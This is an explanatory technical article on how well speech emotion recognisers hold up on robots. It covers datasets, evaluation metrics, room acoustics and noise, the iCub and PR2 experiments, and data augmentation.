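# Robustness of speech emotion recognition in human-robot interaction: noise, speakers and recording conditions

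## What does a speech emotion recogniser predict, and how is it scored?

A speech emotion recogniser is a trained model, today usually a deep neural network, that estimates a speaker's expressed emotion from their voice. Speech emotion recognition is part of affective computing, the study of how computers can detect and respond to human emotion, and draws on signal processing, machine learning, linguistics and psychology. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) lists mental health monitoring, customer service, voice assistants, and social robots that adapt to a user's state as intended applications.

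A speech emotion recogniser takes a stretch of speech, normally one utterance of a few seconds, and outputs either an emotion class, such as anger, or a few numerical values. Grágeda, Busso and colleagues noted in *Speech emotion recognition in real static and dynamic human-robot interaction scenarios* (2024) that most research assumes the user is right next to the microphone. A robot stands a metre or more away, in a room with echoes, with its own fans and motors running beside its microphones, and the people who talk to it are not the people in the training data. Understanding how much performance falls in those conditions requires knowing what the model outputs and what a performance score of, say, 0.5 means.

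### From waveform to prediction

A digital recording is a list of sound-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second, so a recogniser has to turn the 80,000 numbers in a five-second utterance into one answer. Lakomkin, Zamani and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested recognisers on the humanoid robot iCub. They cut the signal into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 500 windows for five seconds of speech. For each window they computed 32 features. Some describe pitch and its irregularity from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next (jitter). Others describe loudness and the matching irregularity in amplitude (shimmer), or the resonances of the vocal tract. Thirteen are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the shape of the sound spectrum.

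Engineers call such features hand-crafted, because people chose each one for its known link to the voice. A network can instead compute its own features from the raw waveform. Grágeda and colleagues, who worked with the mobile robot PR2, tried both. For the hand-crafted version, they summarised the window-by-window measurements as 6,373 statistics per utterance, whatever its length. For the learned version, they used wav2vec 2.0, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, which produces 1,024 features per window. None of these features has a name like "pitch", and some carry information about the words as well as the tone.

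The features then go through a network that detects patterns across time. A recurrent network processes the windows in order and carries a memory forward from one to the next. A convolutional network slides short filters along the sequence. Each filter covers only a few neighbouring windows, but stacking layers extends that range. A transformer, which wav2vec 2.0 uses, compares every window with every other.

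Utterances differ in length, but the output layer needs a fixed-size input, so the model also pools over time. Lakomkin and colleagues averaged their recurrent network's outputs across all windows, while in their convolutional network they kept only the largest value of each feature. The choice could matter in a noisy room, because averaging over the whole utterance reduces the effect of a brief noise such as a door slam, whereas taking the maximum can preserve it.

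What comes last depends on the kind of answer wanted. For classes, the network computes a raw value $z_k$ for each of $K$ emotions, and the softmax function converts these values into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The recogniser outputs the emotion class with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network divides the full probability among the listed emotions even when the input is only fan noise. When the recogniser predicts numerical scores instead, its last layer outputs them directly, usually for arousal (calm to excited), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong).

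Classes are easier to act on than scores, but they lose distinctions that scores keep. In Li's example, hot and cold anger are both negative, but hot anger is high in arousal and dominance while cold anger is low in both. A system with a single "anger" class treats the two alike.

### Labels record what listeners perceived

Researchers train and test such a model on a corpus, a collection of recorded speech with emotion labels. In early corpora, the label was often the emotion an actor was told to portray. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) rejected that practice for *IEMOCAP* because a recording may not convey the intended emotion, and they asked outside raters to label the emotions instead. A recogniser trained on such labels learns to predict what listeners perceive, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

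Speakers and listeners often label the same speech differently. Six of the IEMOCAP actors later labelled their own improvised scenes, and their labels matched the raters' majority label in 60% of turns on average, ranging from 44% to 79% across actors. Individual outside raters matched it in 79%. The comparison favours the raters because their own votes determined the majority, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

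Listeners also disagree with one another. Three raters judged each IEMOCAP turn, and a single emotion got the most votes in 74.6% of turns. Kappa is a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.27 over the whole corpus and rose to 0.35 when Busso and colleagues merged happiness with excitement and grouped the rare emotions together. The raters agreed more often on improvised scenes (83.1% of turns) than on scripted ones (66.9%), because the plays moved gradually from one emotion to another and many turns fell between two emotions.

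More raters and more training reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. For MSP-Podcast, a much larger corpus of natural speech, student raters received weekly feedback, and 430 unreliable online workers were removed along with nearly 45,000 of their annotations. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) still reports a kappa of 0.41 for the main emotion. For 48,180 of the 267,905 turns, about 18%, no emotion received a plurality of votes.

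Disagreement among raters limits what any recogniser can achieve. On IEMOCAP, an individual rater's choice matched the consensus label about 72% of the time, averaged over the emotions, so a model that reached 100% would be fitting something other than how people hear emotion. One way to account for this disagreement is to train a model to predict the distribution of raters' votes instead of a single label. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes a model trained this way on nine categories.

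### IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast

The robot tests by Lakomkin and colleagues and by Grágeda and colleagues rest on these two corpora, and the corpora differ in almost everything.

IEMOCAP comes from the University of Southern California and holds about twelve hours of speech. Seven professional actors and three drama students worked in five mixed-sex pairs. They performed memorised scenes from three plays and improvised scenes from given situations, such as an airline passenger losing baggage or a person grieving for a friend. Two high-quality directional microphones recorded each pair, one pointed at each actor. The corpus has 10,039 turns, averaging 4.5 seconds each.

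The raters watched the videos in sequence, so they saw faces and knew what had happened earlier in the scene. Some labels must therefore depend on facial expressions or previous lines, which a recogniser working from one audio clip doesn't have. This further limits the scores, even without noise.

Studies rarely use all the IEMOCAP categories. Following a common convention, Lakomkin and colleagues kept only anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, and merged excitement into happiness. This left 5,531 utterances, of which 1,708 were neutral, 1,636 happy, 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad.

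Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas built MSP-Podcast from speaking turns in 6,007 freely licensed podcasts, and none of the speakers were acting on instruction. At least five raters labelled each turn with an emotion class and rated its arousal, valence and dominance on seven-point scales. The final release has 409 hours of speech from 3,641 identified speakers. Grágeda and colleagues used the earlier version 1.9, which has 137 hours and 1,354 speakers.

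The corpus is "natural" in the way people speak, but much less so in its sound. An automatic filter rejected clips in which speech was less than 15 decibels stronger than the background noise, clips that were mostly music, and clips with more than one voice. A trained listener then removed noisy clips the filter had missed. Everyday conversation is also mostly neutral, so the makers used existing emotion recognisers to pick out promising turns for labelling. To check the effect of that selection, they assembled one test set, Test 2, without it. Neutral speech makes up 45.8% of Test 2, against less than a third of the whole corpus. A robot in a living room will encounter a mix of emotions closer to that of Test 2, with much more noise.

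### Scores for emotion classes

A score means little unless the test speakers are new to the model, because a network can learn to recognise individual voices and their habits. Lakomkin and colleagues trained a model on four of the five IEMOCAP sessions, tuned it on one speaker from the remaining session and tested it on the other. They repeated this until each of the ten actors had been the test speaker. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) also used different speakers for training and testing.

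The obvious measure, the share of utterances the model gets right, is misleading when some emotions are common and others rare. In MSP-Podcast fear accounts for less than 1% of turns. A model that never predicts fear loses almost nothing in plain accuracy. Researchers therefore prefer unweighted average recall (UAR), which *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) also lists under the name balanced accuracy. The recall $R_k$ of a class is the number of its utterances that the model finds, divided by the number there are. UAR is the plain average over the $K$ classes:

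$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) uses unweighted average recall (UAR) on the four IEMOCAP classes because this measure counts rare emotions as much as common ones. However, a rare class with few test clips can change the score substantially.

With four classes, a model that has learned nothing scores a UAR of 25% on average. Suppose it ignores the audio and picks each class $k$ with a fixed probability $p_k$. Its expected recall for that class is then $p_k$, and since the four probabilities add up to 1, the mean recall is one quarter. This holds whether the model guesses evenly or answers "neutral" every time. A fall in UAR from 60% to 30% therefore cuts the margin over chance from 35 points to 5, a loss of six sevenths. With eight classes the chance level is 12.5%, so UAR figures from tasks with different numbers of emotions are not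 directly comparable.

UAR has a blind spot of its own, because it ignores what a model does wrongly with its favourite answer. Precision fills the gap: it is the share of, say, "anger" predictions that are correct. The F-score of a class combines its precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$$

The macro F-score averages $F_k$ over the classes with equal weight, as *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) explains for that competition's ranking. On the four-class IEMOCAP set, a model that always answers "neutral" scores 31% accuracy and 25% UAR, but its macro F-score is only 0.12 because three of its four F-scores are zero. Guessing uniformly at random among the four classes gives about 0.25 for both UAR and macro F-score. A macro F-score far below the UAR is therefore a sign that the model predicts only one or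 two of the classes.

Current models do clearly better than guessing when the sound is clean, but they are still often wrong. Busso and colleagues fine-tuned three large pre-trained models on the final MSP-Podcast release, and the best reached a macro F-score of 0.36 on a test set with 400 clips for each of eight emotions. Guessing on such a balanced set would give 0.125. In the 2025 competition, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, in *developing a top tier framework in naturalistic conditions challenge* (2025), beat more than 95% of the submissions with a single model that scored just above 0.4. The balanced test set also leaves out turns on which the raters failed to agree, which a robot would have no way of skipping.

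### Scores for arousal, valence and dominance

For numerical predictions, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Write $\rho$ for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predictions $x$ and labels $y$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for their standard deviations, and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ for their means. Then

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

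The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) ranges from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement) (*An audiovisual and contextual approach for categorical and continuous emotion recognition in-the-wild*, 2021). Unlike ordinary correlation, which measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the labels, CCC also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low, or that vary too little or too much.

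If predictions correlate perfectly with the labels ($\rho = 1$) and both standard deviations are 1, but every prediction is one point too high, the CCC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. If the correlation is still perfect and the mean is right, but the predictions vary only half as much as the labels, the CCC is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the model outputs the same number for every clip, $\sigma_x$ is zero and so is the CCC. A model that has learned nothing therefore scores zero on CCC, compared with 25% on four-class UAR.

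A constant offset in the predictions can change how a robot behaves, even if the predictions correlate perfectly with the labels. Suppose a robot slows down whenever predicted arousal passes a fixed threshold. If background noise raises every prediction by a point, the robot will slow down for calm people too.

Of the two robot studies, Grágeda and colleagues report CCC, while Lakomkin and colleagues report Pearson correlation and average error for arousal and valence, and UAR and macro F-score for the classes. CCC can never exceed the size of the Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 on the iCub might correspond to a CCC of 0.6 or to something much lower, and it makes no sense to rank the two robots on these figures.

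CCC also depends on the test set, even when the sound is equally clean. Busso and colleagues' best baseline for valence scored 0.72 on the main MSP-Podcast test set and 0.55 on Test 2, which was assembled without emotion-based selection. Raters also agreed less on Test 2. Most of its clips are closer to neutral, so its labels vary little and an error of the same size lowers CCC more. A fair test of noise therefore has to use the same clips before and after adding noise.

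### What a robot's microphone records

A microphone in a room picks up the speech more than once. The sound arrives first along the straight line from the mouth, then again off the table, the walls and the ceiling, each time later and usually weaker. A reflection whose path is 3.4 metres longer arrives about 10 milliseconds after the direct sound. The room impulse response, written $h$, lists the strength of the sound at every delay. If $s$ is the clean speech and $n$ the noise, the recording $y$ at time $t$ is

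$$y[t] = \sum_{k} h[k]\,s[t-k] + n[t]$$

The sum, a convolution, adds up copies of the speech, each delayed by $k$ samples and scaled by $h[k]$. The response $h$ depends on the positions of the speaker and microphone, so it changes whenever the person walks or the robot turns its head. On a robot, the noise has two parts. One comes from the surroundings, such as a television, and echoes through the room just as the speech does. The other is ego noise, the sound of the robot's own fans, motors and joints.

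The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech, $P_s$, with the power of the noise, $P_n$, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 15 dB, the minimum for inclusion in MSP-Podcast, speech has about 32 times the power of the noise; at 5 dB it has about three times. Grágeda and colleagues set the average SNR to 5 dB at the central position of their robot, well outside the range of their original training clips. SNR does not measure reverberation, so two recordings at 5 dB can differ greatly in how reverberant they are. A test that only mixes noise into clean files at a stated SNR therefore doesn't test robustness to reverberation.

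Distance does much of the damage. Sound from a mouth spreads over an ever larger surface, so the power of the direct sound falls with the square of the distance. Moving the microphone from distance $d_1$ to $d_2$ costs

$$20\log_{10}\frac{d_2}{d_1}\ \text{dB}$$

which is about 6 dB for every doubling. From 0.25 metres, roughly the distance of a desk microphone, to 2 metres is three doublings, or about 18 dB. The direct speech then has one sixty-fourth of its former power. The fans have not moved, though: they sit on the robot, as close to the microphones as before. Speech that stood 23 dB above the fan noise at 0.25 metres stands only 5 dB above it at 2 metres.

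This calculation covers only the direct sound. Reflected sound fills a room more evenly, so the total speech level drops by less than 18 dB, but the share of echo grows with distance. Both robot studies used distances in this range. The iCub's head was 1.6 metres from the loudspeakers. The PR2 stood 2 metres away in the static test. In the moving test it drove back and forth between 1 and 3 metres, which changed the direct sound by nearly 10 dB.

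### Four kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between a model's training conditions (the source) and the conditions in which people use it (the target). The microphone equation describes only a change in the sound, but three other things can change while the acoustics stay the same.

A corpus that the model was not trained on may have speakers with different ages, accents and voices, and IEMOCAP's ten actors cover little of that variation. The speakers may also express emotion differently, since an actor in a quarrel scene projects anger in a way that an irritated podcast guest may not. The labelling rules may differ too. IEMOCAP raters saw video and used five-point scales, while MSP-Podcast uses seven-point scales. Frustration is a main category in IEMOCAP but a secondary one in MSP-Podcast. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts six annotators for IEMOCAP and 1,998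 in its processed version of MSP-Podcast, so a model trained on IEMOCAP learns the rating habits of very few people.

Switching from one corpus to another usually changes several things at once. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting synthetic speech, compares MSP-Podcast with ESD, a corpus in which ten English speakers read the same 350 sentences in a studio-like setting. The two corpora differ in acting, recording conditions, wording and speakers, so if a model trained on one does badly on the other, we can't identify the cause from the drop in performance alone.

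A robot in a home or office faces all four shifts. Its microphones are far from the person speaking, and its motors make noise. It has to deal with visitors, children and older people whose voices may be missing from the corpus. People may talk to a machine differently from how they talk in acted scenes or podcasts. If the robot is meant to notice frustration, the training data may not include it as a main emotion label. The iCub and PR2 studies played existing corpus clips to the robot through loudspeakers, which kept the voices, expressions and labels fixed, so their results measure only the loss from changed sound.

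## Why does a model trained on clean speech fail when a robot records it?

In 2018, Lakomkin and colleagues at the University of Hamburg played the IEMOCAP recordings to an iCub robot and measured how much worse two emotion recognisers performed. The microphones were on the robot, and every recording included the robot's own noise. Bad acoustics were already a known problem. Schuller (2007) had added noise to studio recordings in steps, and had tested spontaneous speech with a headset, a room microphone and artificial echo. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues found that conventional systems get dramatically worse as soon as the microphone moves away from the speaker's mouth.

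### The iCub experiment

The robot was an iCub head surrounded by a screen, with loudspeakers behind the screen, 1.6 metres away. The microphones were inside the head's left and right artificial outer ears. Projectors, computers and power supplies made noise in the room, as did the head itself. The researchers did not adjust the loudness of the clips, so quietly spoken lines also reached the robot quietly.

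The researchers trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on the original IEMOCAP files, holding out each speaker in turn. They tested each network on the original files and on the robot's recordings of the same utterances, so only the sound differed between the two sets. They then repeated everything with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the clips.

| Network | Training | Test recordings | Macro F-score | UAR | Arousal correlation | Valence correlation |
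|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Clean | Original | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.715 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent | Clean | iCub | 0.144 | 0.303 | 0.572 | 0.076 |
| Recurrent | Augmented | Original | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Recurrent | Augmented | iCub | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.330 |
| Convolutional | Clean | Original | 0.505 | 0.532 | 0.687 | 0.412 |
| Convolutional | Clean | iCub | 0.247 | 0.342 | 0.647 | 0.155 |
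| Convolutional | Augmented | Original | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.638 | 0.214 |
| Convolutional | Augmented | iCub | 0.312 | 0.401 | 0.605 | 0.145 |

On the robot's recordings, the recurrent network's margin over the chance UAR of 0.25 fell from 31 percentage points to 5. Its F-score of 0.144 was also far below its UAR of 0.303, which suggests that the network labelled nearly every clip with the same one or two emotions. Lakomkin and colleagues found sad and neutral clips particularly hard to recognise, so those labels were probably anger or happiness, though this is inferred from the scores.

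The convolutional network did slightly worse than the other model on clean speech but clearly better on speech recorded by the robot, so choosing between them by their clean scores would have meant picking the model that failed more badly on the robot.

The convolutional network's arousal predictions were also off by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale, even on the original clips, compared with 0.43 for the recurrent network. The two had similar correlations, so the convolutional network ranked the clips about as well but put them in the wrong place on the scale.

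The loudspeakers, the distance, the room, the projectors and the robot's fans all changed at once between the two tests. Lakomkin and colleagues did not measure their effects separately and give no SNR for the robot's recordings, so their explanation that ego noise causes much of the failure is a hypothesis. People also raise their voices in noise, which a loudspeaker playing recorded clips does not do. *Does the Lombard Effect Improve Emotional Communication in Noise?* (2019) examines this effect. The clips were also acted. *Distant Speech Emotion Recognition in an Indoor Human-robot Interaction Scenario* (Grágeda, Alvarado and colleagues, 2023) was the first to repeat such a robot test with non-acted speech.

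### What augmentation restored and what it cost

Lakomkin and colleagues altered the training clips in four ways, each at random:

- tempo, between 85% and 120% of the original speed
- loudness, between 6 dB quieter and 3 dB louder
- background noise, at a noise-to-signal ratio between 0.5 and 0.9
- room impulse responses from the Aachen database, which covers real rooms

The noise was loud relative to the speech, since a ratio of 0.5 to 0.9 corresponds to an SNR of roughly 0.5 to 3 dB if it refers to power, or 1 to 6 dB if it refers to amplitude. The sounds came from two public collections and included knocks, alarms, crashes and kitchen noise. The researchers excluded clips tagged as speech, crying or coughing, because human voices could interfere with the emotion in the recording. They used no recordings of the iCub or its laboratory.

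Augmentation helped a lot on the robot, but how much depends on the measure. The recurrent network regained about 70% of its lost F-score but only 45% of its lost UAR. The F-score probably improved largely because the network stopped giving almost every clip the same label. The convolutional network regained about a quarter of its lost F-score, and its arousal and valence correlations on the robot fell slightly.

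The researchers ran an ablation, removing one alteration at a time, to find where the recurrent network's improvement came from. Without background noise in training, its F-score on the robot dropped by 36.8%, from 0.411 to about 0.26. Leaving out tempo changes lowered the score by 6%, and leaving out loudness changes lowered it by 2.7%. Without the room responses the score rose by 1.9%, so they gave no measurable benefit. The paper gives no spread across repeated training runs, so differences of two or three per cent could easily be chance, but the 36.8% drop is too large to dismiss that way.

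Echo may still be harmful despite this result. The laboratory may have had little of it at 1.6 metres, or its echo may have differed from that of the Aachen rooms. The ablation also measured only the F-score of one network.

In Lakomkin and colleagues' experiments, adding noise in training lowered the valence correlation on clean speech from 0.525 to 0.426 for the recurrent network and from 0.412 to 0.214, about half, for the convolutional one. Arousal correlations fell too, by 0.04 and 0.05. The F-score for the four emotion classes changed little, rising by 0.009 for the recurrent network and falling by 0.025 for the convolutional one. They concluded that adding noise is safe because it did not significantly hurt performance on clean speech, which is about right for the emotion classes but wrong for valence.

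Even for the emotion classes, the ablation suggests that training with background noise hurts performance on clean speech. If the caption describes the numbers correctly, leaving out the noise while keeping the other three alterations raised the clean F-score by 9.7%, to about 0.59. The network scored 0.531 with no augmentation at all, so the other alterations seem to have helped on clean speech, and adding noise seems to have removed most of that gain. That loss is probably acceptable for a robot that will always hear fans, but it matters for a system that sometimes gets clean audio.

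Changing a clip's tempo can also make its emotion label wrong. In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) asked online workers to compare original IEMOCAP clips with altered ones. When the speed of the whole utterance was changed, perceived arousal differed in 13% of clips at one altered speed and 28% at the other. They advise against changing the speed of a whole utterance by more than 5%. The iCub study changed it by up to 20% and kept the original labels. The tempo changes still improved results on the robot, perhaps because the extra variety mattered more than a minority of wrong labels. However, the ablation did not cover arousal scores, where such wrong labels should do the most harm.

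The benefit of training with noise also depends on what the network receives as input. In *Robustness to Noise for Speech Emotion Classification using CNNs and Attention Mechanisms*, Wijayasingha and Stankovic trained networks on the Berlin corpus, about 500 acted German utterances, plus copies with artificial noise. Adding the noisy copies raised the average F-score in noise only from 0.57 to 0.59 for a network that used ordinary spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for a network that also received a phase-based representation, which uses the timing of the sound waves.

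### How steady noise changes the input

Fan noise doesn't alter all parts of an utterance equally. It barely changes the loud parts and completely changes the quiet ones, because powers add and decibels are logarithms of power. If a stretch of speech has level $L_s$ and unrelated noise has level $L_n$, the level of the mixture is on average

$$L = 10\log_{10}\left(10^{L_s/10}+10^{L_n/10}\right)$$

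Take a 25-millisecond window (a frame) in the middle of a vowel, at −20 dB relative to the loudest level the recorder can store, and a frame from a pause, at −60 dB. Now switch on a fan that reaches the microphone at −30 dB:

$$\text{vowel: } 10\log_{10}(10^{-2}+10^{-3}) = -19.6\ \text{dB}$$

$$\text{pause: } 10\log_{10}(10^{-6}+10^{-3}) = -30.0\ \text{dB}$$

The vowel is 0.4 dB louder, an unnoticeable change, but the pause is 30 dB louder. The mean level of the two frames rises by about 15 dB, from −40 to −24.8 dB, and the difference between them shrinks from 40 dB to about 10 dB. A network trained only on clean recordings therefore processes the frames as if they came from a person who talks loudly and hardly ever pauses.

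Noise has the same effect along the frequency axis. A vowel has strong energy at the resonances of the vocal tract and much less in between. Noise changes these peaks little but raises the energy between them, so the spectrum becomes flatter. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients describe the shape of the spectrum, and because they are computed from the logarithms of band energies, they respond strongly to changes in the weak bands.

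Feature normalisation then passes the error on. Lakomkin and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature over the clean training set, and used those fixed values in every test:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the training mean for level was −40 dB and the standard deviation was 20 dB. The clean vowel enters the network as +1 and the clean pause as −1. With the fan on, the vowel is still +1, but the pause rises to +0.5, a value that came from fairly loud speech in training.

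Computing the mean and standard deviation from recordings made in the noisy room instead would return the vowel to +1 and the pause to −1 in the two-frame example. But real speech has more than two levels. With the fan running, a pause at −60 dB and a soft consonant at −45 dB both end up within 0.2 dB of −30 dB. Rescaling can stretch that small difference, but it stretches the random fluctuations of the noise just as much.

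Leem, Fulford and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, tested how well such rescaling works. They trained networks on clean MSP-Podcast speech, using 65 hand-crafted features. For the noisy tests, they played the speech from one portable device and old radio shows from another, and recorded the mixture on a smartphone. They moved the devices to produce SNRs of about 10, 5 and 0 dB. They normalised the features separately for each noisy condition, using 7,800 recordings from that condition, which is more than a robot entering a new room would have.

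| Condition | Arousal CCC | Dominance CCC | Valence CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.572 | 0.505 | 0.212 |
| 10 dB | 0.278 | 0.288 | 0.097 |
| 5 dB | 0.228 | 0.262 | 0.076 |
| 0 dB | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.058 |

At 10 dB, where speech still has ten times the power of the noise, agreement is roughly half what it was on clean speech. The further drop from 10 dB to 0 dB is much smaller. Leem and colleagues avoided the fixed normalisation used on the iCub and still saw a large loss, so that normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

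Wijayasingha and Stankovic found the same steep initial drop with far fainter noise. One of their networks, which used only the phase-based representation, had an F-score of 0.75 on clean speech. The score fell to 0.49 at an SNR of 35 dB, where speech has about 3,000 times the power of the noise, and then stayed at about 0.50 down to 15 dB. Noise that faint can change the near-silent parts of a studio recording without hiding the vowels. This fits the calculation above, although Wijayasingha and Stankovic did not test which parts of the clips caused the drop.

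### Pitch and the failure of single features

Noise upsets pitch differently, because pitch isn't a sum of powers. A program has to find it. A voice at 200 vibrations per second produces a waveform that repeats every 5 milliseconds, and one common method is to shift the signal against itself and look for the delay at which the two copies match best. For a perfectly regular voice the match at that delay, $T$, is 1. Noise that doesn't repeat adds to the total power but not to the match, which drops to

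$$r(T) = \frac{P_s}{P_s+P_n}$$

At an SNR of 10 dB the match is still 0.91, but that SNR is an average. A syllable 10 dB softer than average has an SNR of 0 dB, where the match is 0.5. The program may then detect no voice in the frame, or report twice or half the true pitch, an error of an octave. A humming motor adds another problem because its sound also repeats, so the program can report the motor's pitch during pauses in speech.

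Jitter and shimmer are even easier to distort. Jitter of 1% in a 200-hertz voice means that successive vibrations differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds, less than the gap between two samples at 16,000 per second. If noise shifts the detected start of each vibration even slightly, it can hide a difference that small.

Leem and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained a separate network on each of the 65 features and ranked the features. On clean speech, pitch was the best single feature for valence and among the best 20 for arousal and dominance. At 10 dB, it was no longer in the top 20 for any of the three. Measures of overall energy and of how fast the spectrum changes were much less affected by the noise.

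On clean speech, the network that used all 65 features beat every single-feature network. In noise, 43 of the 65 single-feature networks did significantly better than the full one for valence. In a journal follow-up, *Selective Acoustic Feature Enhancement for Speech Emotion Recognition with Noisy Speech* (Leem, Fulford and colleagues, 2024), only five single features did worse than the full set. Extra features can hurt because a network learns fixed weights for its inputs. If some inputs become wildly wrong, the network still weights them as it did in clean speech.

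Removing the features that noise distorts therefore improves recognition in noise but worsens it on clean speech, where those features are often useful. With a selected tenth of the features, arousal CCC at 10 dB rose from 0.278 to 0.346, but on clean speech it fell from 0.572 to 0.414.

### Sadness, arousal and valence

The iCub results for sadness, arousal and valence look different from one another, and noise probably harms each for a different reason.

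Lakomkin and colleagues hypothesise that sad speech had a lower SNR at the robot's microphones because the actors spoke most of the sad lines quietly. In the fan example, a sad vowel 10 dB softer than the first vowel would be at −30 dB, as loud as the noise, and the mixture would be at −27 dB, only 3 dB above the pauses. Augmentation made neutral speech easier to recognise on the robot, but sad speech remained very difficult. This would be expected if the noise had covered the speech, because training can teach a network to ignore noise but not to recover speech that the noise has masked.

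However, the researchers did not measure the SNR of each emotion. Another possible explanation is that a network recognizes sad speech by its softness and pauses, and noise removes both cues even where the words are clearly audible. Playing all the clips at equal loudness would help separate the two explanations. If sadness were still the worst class, masking could not be the main cause.

On the robot, the recurrent network trained without augmentation mostly overestimated arousal. Lakomkin and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to ignore frames containing only noise and treated them as excited speech. This is plausible because, by the calculation above, those frames have levels that belonged to loud speech in training. Chen, Hirschberg and Tsao (2023), in *Noise robust speech emotion recognition with signal-to-noise ratio adapting speech enhancement*, built a system that withholds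 a prediction when there is only background noise, because recognisers can find emotion in it. Leem, Fulford and colleagues (2024), in *Keep, Delete, or Substitute*, similarly trained a model to keep the clean frames and discard the noisy ones.

If noise raises the arousal predictions for all clips by about the same amount, excited people still score higher than calm ones. That would explain why the arousal correlation only fell from 0.715 to 0.572 in the recurrent network and from 0.687 to 0.647 in the convolutional one. Pooling may explain the larger drop in the recurrent network, which averages over time and so includes pauses that noise has filled. The convolutional network takes the maximum, which will often come from a loud frame that noise hardly affects. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this is a guess that the study can't confirm.

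The recurrent network's valence predictions declined much more. Their correlation fell to 0.076, close to no relationship, and their average error rose from 0.66 to 1.00 on the five-point scale. Eyben, Weninger and Schuller (2013), in *Affect recognition in real-life acoustic conditions*, had already found a similar difference between arousal and valence with an older type of classifier. They used only 154 acted clips and classified arousal and valence as either high or low, so chance was 50%. When they trained the classifier on clean speech, UAR for arousal fell from 77.2% on clean clips to an average of 74.7% over a wide range of noisy, echoing conditions. UAR for valence fell from 61.7% to 53.1%, losing about three quarters of its margin over chance.

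Part of the reason is that valence is hard to hear in the tone of voice even without noise. A person can deliver good news and bad news equally loudly. Lakomkin and colleagues point out that valence also depends on the words, which their 32 features hardly capture. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* supports this with cleaner data. A model that used only pitch and the energy in a set of frequency bands reached a CCC of 0.73 for arousal but 0.33 for valence, while features from large pre-trained models raised valence to between 0.60 and 0.71. A recogniser without access to the words must rely on subtle cues such as pitch, which noise destroys early.

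How fragile valence seems compared with arousal also depends on the measure. In the smartphone recordings, CCC fell almost equally at 10 dB, by 54% for valence and 51% for arousal. The arousal predictions on the iCub seem robust partly because correlation, unlike CCC, ignores their main error, an upward shift.

### Fans, door slams, voices and echo

Jaiswal and Mower Provost compared disturbances using the same network and clips. They added natural sounds such as rain, human sounds such as coughing, and household sounds such as creaking doors to IEMOCAP, either briefly at the start of an utterance or throughout. The network sorted arousal and valence into low, medium and high, so chance was a UAR of 0.33. On clean speech it reached 0.67 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. Their table lists the drops in score without a unit. The drops only make sense as percentages of the clean score, because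 as percentage points they would put the network far below chance.

| Disturbance | Loss in arousal UAR | Loss in valence UAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sound at the start, then fading | 21–25% | 24–25% |
| Continuous sound, 20 dB | 31–33% | 34–39% |
| Continuous sound, 10 dB | 34–37% | 39–42% |
| Continuous sound, 0 dB | 40% | 41–42% |
| Echo | 36% | 37% |

How long a sound lasted affected recognition more than what kind of sound it was. Rain, coughs and creaking doors reduced performance by similar amounts at the same level, while a sound that faded after the start reduced it clearly less than one that continued. As in the smartphone recordings, most of the loss had already occurred at the mildest noise level. At 0 dB, the valence score had fallen to about 0.35, barely above chance.

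A brief sound such as a door slam corrupts only some frames, so a network can in principle rely on the others. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that training on other sounds with the same timing recovered much of the lost performance, and speculate that the network learns to give the start of an utterance less weight. Similarly, a narrow-band sound leaves other frequencies usable. In Wijayasingha and Stankovic's recordings, an alarm affected mainly a narrow band around 2,100 hertz, whereas an air conditioner, a vacuum cleaner or rain covers a broad range of frequencies. A robot's fan noise is harder to work around because it is continuous and covers a fairly broad range.

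Noise that brought the network most of the way down to chance had much less effect on human listeners. Jaiswal and Mower Provost made ten altered versions of each of 900 clips, and three workers compared each version with the clean original and decided whether the emotion was the same. Echo and background sounds, even loud ones, rarely changed the emotion they heard. The emotional information was evidently still in the sound, but the network failed to use it. Hearing the original did make the task somewhat easier for the workers than judging the noisy clip alone would be.

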